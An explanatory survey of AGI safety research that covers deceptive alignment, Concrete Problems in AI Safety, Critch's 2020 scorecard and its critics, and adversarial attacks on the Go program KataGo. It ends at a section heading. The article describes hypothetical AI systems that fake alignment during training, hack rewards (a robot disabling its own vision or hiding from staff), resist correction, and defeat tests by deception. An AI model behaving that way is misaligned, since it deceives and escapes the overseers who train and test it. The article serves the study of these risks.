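# AGI Safety Research Beyond Deceptive Alignment: The Main Areas and What They Contribute

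## What AGI safety research covers besides deception

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI safety research studies how such a system might cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the field took shape while AGI was still a distant prospect, so its subject matter is mixed. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, others attack image classifiers or try to forecast when particular abilities will arrive, and a growing number study how societies might cope with accidents.

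The definition above is close to the one in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets a more exact threshold, planning for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both definitions concern only what a system can do, not what it tries to do. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. Everitt and colleagues treat this as separate from making the system more intelligent, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If he is right, systems will not acquire good goals just by becoming more capable.

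Much of the writing on alignment concerns deceptive alignment, a hypothesised failure that could go unnoticed. In this case, a system with goals other than the intended ones behaves well in training because doing so serves its goals later.

### How deceptive alignment could arise

The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score on some measure. The algorithm works from the model's outputs and has no direct access to any goal that produces them. The paper describes a setting in which pressing a button always lights a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else lights it. If the score depends on the lamp, a model that maximises lamplight and a model that maximises button presses will behave identically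 and get the same score. Training can therefore leave a capable model with a goal that nobody intended.

Deception can arise if the model also has information about its own training. Suppose it can represent the fact that low scores lead to changes in its parameters, and its goal concerns what happens both before and after those changes. A change might replace the goal, which would be a loss by the current goal's standard. The model therefore does best to score well while changes are possible and pursue its own goal afterwards.

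Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Its trainers want it to go to the top left corner, A, but it has learned the goal of reaching the top right corner, B, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs. In the first two, any wrong move leads the training algorithm to replace the agent's goal with the intended one. The last three are deployment, when training no longer changes the agent. An agent that heads for B in the first run gets there once, loses its goal, and goes to A in the other four. An agent that goes to A in both training runs keeps its goal and reaches B three times. With *n* deployment runs, pretending gets the agent to B *n* times instead of once, so in this toy world it is the better strategy as soon as the agent expects more than one run after training.

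Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent's goal must extend across parameter updates; otherwise the agent has no reason to care how training changes it and will pursue what it can get now. The agent must also have some model of what training selects for, or it has no reason to give anything up in the current run. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, because it gains nothing by pretending forever. Hubinger and colleagues did not know how often real training would produce goals that extend across updates, but they thought the likeliest source was a task that rewards planning from one episode to the next.

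Deceptive alignment drew so much attention partly because it undermines testing, which is largely how developers learn about a model. A deceptively aligned model would pass the tests because passing serves the very goal the testers are trying to detect. More training might not help either. Once a model behaves perfectly for ulterior reasons, its scores no longer depend on its goal, so training gives the goal little reason to change. The consequences could also be very serious. Hubinger and colleagues relay a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which many such systems, which by then run much of the world's infrastructure, stop cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

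Estimates of how likely this is are still personal judgments. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of the same hypothesis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) gave about 25% as his own probability that standard training methods would produce such a system, given that they were already producing goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. Newer evidence addresses only part of the hypothesis. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A deceptive model would need something like that ability to know when to behave, but the finding does not show that any model has a long-range goal to protect.

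### Three surveys of the wider field

Researchers had identified many other safety problems before 2019. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues studied accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They looked for problems that researchers could start running experiments on immediately. They thought discussing superintelligence was unnecessary for this and tended to lack precision. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

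"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Two come from giving the robot the wrong objective. If its reward depends only on the task, it may knock over a vase because that is faster, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can judge whether the robot is meeting its objective, but can't do so often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two problems arise from the learning process. Safe exploration means experimenting with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with differences between training and use, since habits learned in an office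 could be dangerous on a factory floor.

All of these problems can arise without the robot having a hidden agenda. The example closest to a hidden agenda is a variant of reward hacking in which the robot hides whenever people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes, but a badly chosen reward is enough to explain even that behaviour.

The problems are harder to patch than they look. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office holds too many breakable things to list. A more general penalty could be based on the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state, *sᵢ*, and its initial state, *s₀*. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that people make. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This removes that fault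 but introduces another, because suddenly doing nothing is drastic for a robot carrying a heavy box. They also considered a penalty on the robot's influence, measured by how much information its possible actions carry about future states. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

Two years later, Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas of several groups, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical work on agents. They sorted the problems in those agendas into seven clusters.

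| Cluster | Central question | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can people get an AGI to work towards the right goals? | A boat-racing agent with a slightly wrong reward went in circles and hit obstacles instead of winning |
| Reliability | Will the agent keep pursuing the goals its designers gave it? | An agent able to edit its own reward function might do so |
| Corrigibility | If the design contains an error, will the agent cooperate with people who try to fix it? | Researchers built variants of common learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions |
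| Security | Can the agent withstand adversaries? | Small changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it badly |
| Safe learning | Can the agent avoid fatal mistakes while it learns? | A standard game-playing agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand the agent's decisions? | DeepMind researchers gave agents tests from psychology in a simulated 3D world |
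| Societal consequences | What will AGI do to law, the economy, politics and war? | Only the agenda linked to the Future of Life Institute was broad enough to cover these |

They added five problems that had received less attention. An AGI might create subagents to help with a task, and these could keep running after someone had shut the original down. The usual theory of rational agents treats the agent and its environment as separate, but a robot is part of the world it acts on. In multi-agent systems, it is unclear what counts as a single agent when copies of a program act in parallel. Agents that reason about their own reasoning run into logical paradoxes. Christiano had also argued that one idealised method of prediction can be manipulated, because the hypotheses it weighs may contain simulated agents with an interest in the outcome. Everitt and colleagues were unsure whether this would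 affect any practical system. Their twelve headings do not include deception.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards what happens once people use a system. In May of that year scientists, companies and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to revise a set of research priorities from 2025. The resulting document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, has four pillars. Risk assessment covers judging how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a system before release, and control covers monitoring it afterwards and intervening when necessary. Societal resilience covers preparing for failures and misuse that the other measures don't prevent, for example by reporting incidents, patching vulnerable software quickly and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. The participants made resilience a separate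 pillar only in 2026, because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. The document covers deception largely as a threat to the validity of tests, and one of its priorities is to design evaluations that still work when a model recognises them.

The Singapore participants considered only general-purpose AI, not narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, because a United Nations panel was to assess broader concerns. Such decisions separate the study of advanced AI from older work on narrower systems, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have long disagreed about whether that separation is wise.

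### A count of published papers

A research agenda reflects what its writers consider important, which may differ from what most researchers work on. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to measure what researchers work on by reviewing published papers. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works, including the paper by Amodei and colleagues, added 117. The reviewers screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and excluded those that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with safety, or applied only to one specialised domain. They kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

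They then sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. From the most common to the least common, the eight types are:

1. noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that throw a classifier off;
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose inner workings nobody can inspect;
3. system misspecification, where designers get the requirements or modelling choices wrong;
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that diverge from human preferences;
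5. unsafe exploration by agents that learn through trial and error;
6. adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs or training data to make a system fail;
7. non-stationary distributions, meaning data that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, a group that includes theoretical work on agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction.

The last and smallest group contains the papers that address existential risk directly. Concern about models acquiring their own goals in training, the starting point for deceptive alignment, falls under lack of control enforcement. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an essay on the same review, adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar conclude that AI safety is best understood as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that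 equating it with preventing extinction misdescribes the research.

The count is persuasive evidence that the research is broad, but it is a poor guide to how much attention deception gets. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and covered mostly peer-reviewed work, so it missed many preprints, much of what AI companies publish, and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the debate about deceptive alignment took place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. The search terms may also partly explain why noise and outliers topped the list. In statistics, "robust" commonly describes a method that tolerates bad data, so searching for that word probably returned many papers on noise.

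### Five research areas and two questions

Much of the safety research outside deception falls into five areas. Robustness research studies how to keep a system's behaviour acceptable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Containment research studies how to limit what a system can reach or affect outside the environment it runs in. Foundations research, often called agent foundations, uses mathematics to study what goal-directed agents are and how they reason and choose. Forecasting research tries to estimate when AI systems will acquire particular abilities and what will follow. Governance research studies the laws, standards and institutions that shape who may build and use these systems, and on what terms. Other divisions are possible, and in 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored a different set of ten areas.

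The value of a result from any of these areas to someone worried about AGI depends a good deal on whether the failure it addresses would occur in a system that deceives nobody. Hubinger and colleagues themselves give a clear example, a cleaning robot that has learned the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to find is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a room with a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. The robot doesn't have to hide anything or understand its own training to fail this way, because its goal was a proxy for the right one and stopped working when the room changed.

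Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise between many parties with no single one at fault. Deception is one part of misalignment, which they define broadly enough to include harm that a system makes no attempt to hide. They use "mistake" to mean harm that the system did not know it would cause, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should make severe harm far less likely when there is no adversary than it is from misuse or misalignment. If they are right, a failure that needs no deception is easier to study and also less in need of new research.

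It also matters whether the lesson holds as systems grow more capable. Another of Hubinger and colleagues' robots has the goal of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans perfectly well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is gone for good, and it stops cleaning once it understands the world better. Its good behaviour depended on a limitation, so its owners could not have used the weaker robot's record to predict how the stronger one would behave. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues thought containment might fail against a highly intelligent AGI but still be useful for more limited ones.

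Shah and colleagues deal with the difficulty by assuming that general capability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Developers could then test their methods at each stage and find the flawed ones in time. Progress could still be fast, since they find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research and leave people very little time to react. If a single step did lead from chatbots to a system that could make all human economic activity obsolete, they think developers would very likely meet a major problem they had not foreseen.

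## A 2020 scorecard of ten research areas and the replies to it

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives ten existing research fields scores out of ten, to help people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI choose a field. Andrew Critch, a mathematician by training, was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made almost no attempt to defer to other researchers, because he hoped that unpolished opinions would start a debate.

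The helpfulness marks estimate how much new results in a field would reduce existential risk, given who is likely to use them. Some of these marks are very low partly because many of those users will have no interest in preventing extinction. The educational value marks estimate how much a researcher who does want to prevent extinction would learn from working in the field.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value |
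|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for the effects of machine-learning systems | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | How to make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Fairness | How to make the decisions of learning systems fair, under various definitions | 6/10 | 5/10 |
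| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines, usually physical robots, can work together | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | General methods to stop a system causing unintended harm during a task | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | Definitions and theorems about agents and their decisions | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several systems learn by trial and error while interacting | 2/10 | 6/10 |
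| Robustness to changed conditions | How to keep a system safe when its surroundings differ from those in training | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | How to infer what people want in a form that can guide a system | 1/10 | 4/10 |

Critch posted the scorecard on the AI Alignment Forum, where many readers considered preference learning central to the safety problem. He admitted he was somewhat nervous about telling them he had given it one point.

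### Safety, alignment and existential safety

Critch's definitions help explain the low mark for preference learning. By AI safety he meant getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including a self-driving car crash. Alignment meant roughly what it did above, getting a system to do what someone wants. Existential safety meant preventing AI from posing risks as morally serious as human extinction. He objected to blogs that treated the three as near-synonyms, because readers could then assume that any progress on alignment helps prevent extinction. About half his reason for writing was the worry that this assumption is false. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, but he expected the worst dangers to come from many people and many systems.

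The worry comes from a longer report that Critch had just finished with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses 29 research directions without ranking them. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed, even if they all agreed to try. Such a system might not need general intelligence. A virus can kill a much cleverer organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger thought that machines able to replicate quickly, or to manipulate whole nations, might overwhelm people in a similar way. Most large and irreversible changes to the planet would probably be fatal to people, because they need particular temperatures, clean water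 and breathable air, which machines do not.

ARCHES also explains why aligning one system with one person might not prevent this. Once somebody can delegate a task to an AI system, others will copy the ability, and soon many systems will be interacting. Their combined behaviour could result in a catastrophe even if no single system caused it. This could happen without deception, with every system openly doing what its owner asked. The people affected will also disagree about what they want, so making a system obey one overseer doesn't settle who that overseer should be.

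### How research can help a law to pass

Critch's main argument is about "governance demand", his term for social or political pressure on companies to make AI produce or avoid some effect on society as a whole. People might demand, for example, that AI be fair, not damage civic life, or not lead to human extinction.

A requirement usually has to look technically achievable before it can become law, so companies that dislike a demand can resist it by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. This is harder to say if the necessary methods are one year of research away rather than ten, and harder still if someone has already published them. Critch concluded that computer scientists should try to guess which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start on the methods early, which he thought was the most important thing they could do for existential safety. When a company adopts such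 a method, it shows the public that its competitors could probably do the same, which makes the demand more likely to become a law or a professional standard. He also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, since that would make honest claims of feasibility less credible.

By this argument, fairness research is useful even if unfair algorithms could never threaten human survival. The public was already demanding fairness in 2020, and Critch believed that meeting this demand would make AI governance in general more credible. He hoped the work would also get researchers used to thinking about society as a whole, and that a concern for fairness would be a reason not to let a few people risk everyone's survival.

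Critch argued for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. Most companies may not create synthetic viruses, and those with permission must follow standard safety procedures and let outside auditors check that they do. In 2020, a technology company could build almost any algorithm, however dangerous, in a private laboratory under its own rules. Critch hoped that researchers who were uneasy about products nobody could inspect would extend that concern to companies nobody could inspect. He gave accountability a low mark for educational value only because there was so little technical work on it to learn from.

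Critch gave robustness to changed conditions one point because companies will fund the research without public pressure, since they cannot sell products that fail whenever the surroundings change. He expected the results mostly to help them release more AI sooner. He gave preference learning the same score for a similar reason. He thought it would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements.

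The weakest step in Critch's argument is the one from fairness to preventing extinction. His best evidence for it is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He thought the law was flawed but extremely valuable because it established that governments would regulate companies' use of data, leaving later reformers to argue only about the details. This reasonably explains how one law makes it easier to pass another on the same subject. It is less clear that rules about data or bias would help pass rules to prevent extinction, which might require companies to give up far more.

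### The arithmetic of a million operations

Critch illustrated the danger of large numbers with a short calculation. He listed operations that he expected to happen at least a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, a company using a system in a new setting, or one AI system upgrading another. Suppose that each operation avoids disaster with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *N* of them do so is *p*ᴺ. For this to be 55% when *N* is a million,

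*N* × ln *p* = ln 0.55 ≈ −0.598, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994.

Each operation must therefore be about 99.99994% safe, which allows roughly six failures in ten million. A failure rate of one in a million sounds low, but it would leave only a 37% chance that all of them went well. For harms that add up, such as pollution, keeping the total below 100 units means averaging less than 0.0001 units per operation. (Critch wrote 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than his example requires.)

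The answer depends heavily on assuming that the operations are independent. If all million use the same design, and that design is either always safe or never safe, being 55% sure of the design is enough. Real cases probably fall in between, because copies of a system share their faults but work in different places, and the world changes around them. Critch himself asked how anyone could know that an operation would be safe a million times, given that it had been safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting. He recognised this as a question about robustness, and it was his main reason for calling that field educational.

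### Whether reliability research makes AI safer or only earlier

Christiano responded to that admission in the comments under Critch's post. In his view, robustness research is basically for checking that a property will hold later, using only tests done during training. He wondered whether Critch thought this was the easy part of the problem or that the field was making no progress on it.

Christiano also questioned the claim that better methods mostly speed up release. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, in which case research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the research, it might release a system that scores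 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. With the research, it might release one that scores 6 for reliability and 4 for speed, which would be safer for the public.

Critch replied that Christiano had more or less understood him correctly. He believed that reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. In his view, slower progress on robustness would delay the release of transformative technology much more than it would improve the technology's quality or safety at release. He did not oppose robustness research, but he did not think it would do much for humanity's long-term fate.

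Neither of them offered data on how companies make these decisions, so the score of 1/10 rests on an untested guess about commercial behaviour. The guess is most plausible for faults that customers notice, because those reduce sales even without regulation. It applies less well to rare failures that mainly hurt other people, where a company may have no fixed standard to reach. Krueger describes a similar danger, "the ditch of danger", in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful while remaining untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. This supports Critch's fear of partial progress, though a company already in this position would still be better off with more reliable systems.

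Christiano also disagreed with Critch about alignment. Critch had described two ways it might help with existential safety, as a metaphor for governing AI's effects on the whole world and as a means of controlling powerful systems built to make the world safer. Critch thought the second amounted to taking over the world. Christiano saw a simpler benefit, which was that alignment would make AI systems less likely to try to do things nobody wants. Such behavior could be very bad if the systems were much more competent than people. Firms and governments could also use aligned systems, and such systems could represent people in markets and democracies. If these institutions were not good enough, Christiano thought the remedy was to improve them, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do that.

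Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power would not automatically make society better able to survive. A system also has to fit into society, he argued, which requires it to be transparent and visibly fair and beneficial to people other than its user. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than single systems having the wrong objectives. Much of the disagreement therefore came from their different estimates of the risks, as Christiano had suspected.

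Two other commenters reached different scores from Critch's own premises. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper described above, expected most public demands to be that a system satisfy some vague property, such as fairness. To comply, a company would have to train the system towards that property and then make sure that it still held in unfamiliar situations. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness, the two areas with the lowest marks. A commenter called Nisan made a similar point about alignment, that better techniques might legitimise the demand that companies not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. These objections are good because they accept Critch's argument about governance and still undermine his ranking. His best defence is that companies will do this work without being asked, which depends on his guess about commercial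 incentives.

### Whether public demands are good, and whether they need new research

Daniel Filan, another commenter, complained that Critch wrote as if public demands for accountability were generally good. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Other rules come from people who know little about an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. Filan thought most people would consider either conservative American states' abortion laws or liberal states' gun laws an example of this. He accepted that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help with existential safety, since nearly everyone wants to survive and insiders may underestimate the danger of their own technology.

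Critch answered that he valued the European privacy law because it had started a process in which governments decide what companies may design their systems to do, not because it was a typical example of what the public demands. He considered fairness useful because people fight less when they are treated fairly, and it mattered little to him that researchers had not yet found the best definition. He disagreed with Filan's analysis but adopted his conclusion that researchers should support only demands that are actually legitimate. This concession makes a field's score depend on which demands its results end up serving, which is hard to know in advance.

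Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, disputed the premise that laws have to come after research. Medical device makers must document every step of development and quality control, even when the device contains AI. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman saw no technical obstacle to imposing the same duties on companies that build other powerful AI systems, so he ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch had. He ranked corrigibility higher because he saw no low-tech substitute for it.

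Critch did not reply to Holtman in the thread, and his own comparison with drug companies supports Holtman's case, because permits, standard procedures and outside audits are mostly administrative, and governments could demand them without waiting for a breakthrough. Research matters more when an auditor needs to know what a system will do. Complete records show how the developers worked and which tests they ran, but they cannot show whether the system has a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to test for. This problem is likely to grow as systems become more capable. Another commenter asked Critch for worked examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay. The post needed them, because Holtman's objection applies to some demands much more than to others.

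### Other people's rankings

Later rankings of the same kinds of research came out differently. A post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, co-written by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, rated the importance of research problems on a three-point scale. It gave the top mark to adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a system fail, and to anomaly detection, which means noticing when a situation is unlike anything in training. The comparison with Critch's 1/10 for robustness is fair at least for anomaly detection, since Critch's reading list for that area included an earlier paper by Hendrycks on anomaly detection.

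The post's reasoning is quite different from Critch's. One AI system may be trained to maximise a score that another system assigns as a stand-in for human values. If the scoring system is easy to fool, the first system may learn to fool it. Anomaly detection might catch such failures, or a deceptive system, before they do much harm. The post also favours research that does little to make AI more capable in general, and describes most work in these two areas as meeting that condition. Critch objected that robustness research speeds up deployment, so the two rankings differ partly because of different views about the research's side effects. However, the three-point scale is too coarse to settle much, and honesty, moral decision-making and transparency also got the top mark.

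O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, collected more opinions. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents picked the broad categories they knew best and used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
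- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The top five areas are listed below, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
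| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of these positions depend on very few people. Three respondents gave the top area full marks for importance. If one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. With a 3, it would have come sixth. Different people rated each area, so a gap between two areas may only mean that one group was more generous. O'Brien and colleagues first recruited researchers who had been first author on papers in each area, and because the answers were anonymous, they could not check whether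 people favoured their own work. They advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. The result for the sixth-placed area, uncovering hidden or unmeasured abilities, is more reliable because it had 16 raters, the most of any area, and they agreed closely.

The survey cannot be used to test Critch's high marks for fairness and accountability, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, including all six on fairness and all four on accountability. Some of his other marks can be compared with the rankings of the remaining 76 areas. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, which fits his 8/10. Two topics from agent foundations ranked 53rd and 59th, in line with his 3/10 for helpfulness. He gave computational social choice 7/10, but the area that includes social choice theory ranked only 64th, though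 just five people rated its importance.

Different definitions may explain some of the mismatch. A disaster that kills 100 people is far short of extinction. Critch was also thinking about laws that might take decades to arrive, while the survey's respondents had to imagine what $10 million could achieve in two years. That limit counts against slow or expensive work. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance, as high as testing for deception, but came 44th because its tractability score was only 2.75.

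Critch does not appear to have published new scores since 2020. Critch (2024) extended the underlying argument in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, writing that no technical field, including alignment and safety, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. This is consistent with his low marks for alignment work, but it also makes any single mark for a whole field less informative. The 2020 marks were also judgments about additional work at that time. Critch rated interpretability 6/10 for neglect in 2020 and expected this to fall to 2/10 by 2030 as companies found commercial uses for it. He added that he might become less enthusiastic about the field if all its work came to serve commercial or military goals.

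## Robustness: superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A system's average-case performance is how well it does in the situations it usually meets. Its worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations that suit it least, including any that an opponent sets up on purpose. Critch's complaint that robustness research mostly speeds up product releases leaves open whether better average-case performance also brings better worst-case performance. The board game Go provides a well-studied example where it doesn't, so companies can't count on getting robust systems just by making them more capable.

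In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Many experts had said beforehand that even one win would be a success, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Three years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that one of them, Kellin Pelrine, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone advantage. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat almost anyone. Pelrine won by copying a strategy discovered by another program, which plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

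### How KataGo chooses its moves

KataGo combines a neural network with a search, as its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network takes a board position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search tries the likely moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, then the positions after those. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

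Without search, the 2022 version of KataGo played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. It became superhuman at around 64 search visits per move, and at 4,096 it was far stronger than any person.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The network plays better with search than without it, so Wu trained it to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

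### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They could run the victim's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters. They trained the adversary much as KataGo itself was trained, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was not to copy the victim. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so it played early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more.

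A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version.

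Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary used 600 visits and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), which they estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later paper by some of the same researchers used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute and put the share at 10%.

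The adversary beat KataGo, which beats every human amateur, but still lost to amateurs itself. Those losses matter because beating KataGo by being better at Go would have shown nothing about robustness.

### A ring that looks safe

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

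The adversary wins with what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. It places a small group where KataGo can surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones gradually join into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would almost every time, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the entire ring, which decides the game. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the method to human players and advises them not to worry if the race to capture looks unwinnable.

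For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wu theorizes that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Looped groups are also rare in KataGo's games against itself, so training does little to correct the error.

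KataGo loses these games because it misjudges a kind of position. It is not deceiving anyone, and its objective is not a poor proxy, since winning is exactly what its designers want. Shah and colleagues would call the misjudgment a mistake, and they argued that ordinary engineering can deal with most mistakes when there is no adversary. KataGo's history partly supports them. Many people had used the program since its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before they did. The flaw did little harm until someone looked for it, but years of heavy public use had not revealed it either.

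### Three definitions of robustness

Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the results, along with two defences of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They first had to define success, since even a sensible Go program will lose to a stronger one.

A program is *human-robust* if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would have avoided. In the more exact test, an observer who knows everything may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better.

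Suppose a program uses a fixed amount of computing power per move. Its *training-compute robustness* at level *p* is the least training compute needed to produce an opponent that uses no more computing power per move and beats it in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games. At the 50% level, this can never exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because an identical copy would win half the games. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since an untried attack might need less compute.

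*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program is not robust in this sense if it needs a larger increase in search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

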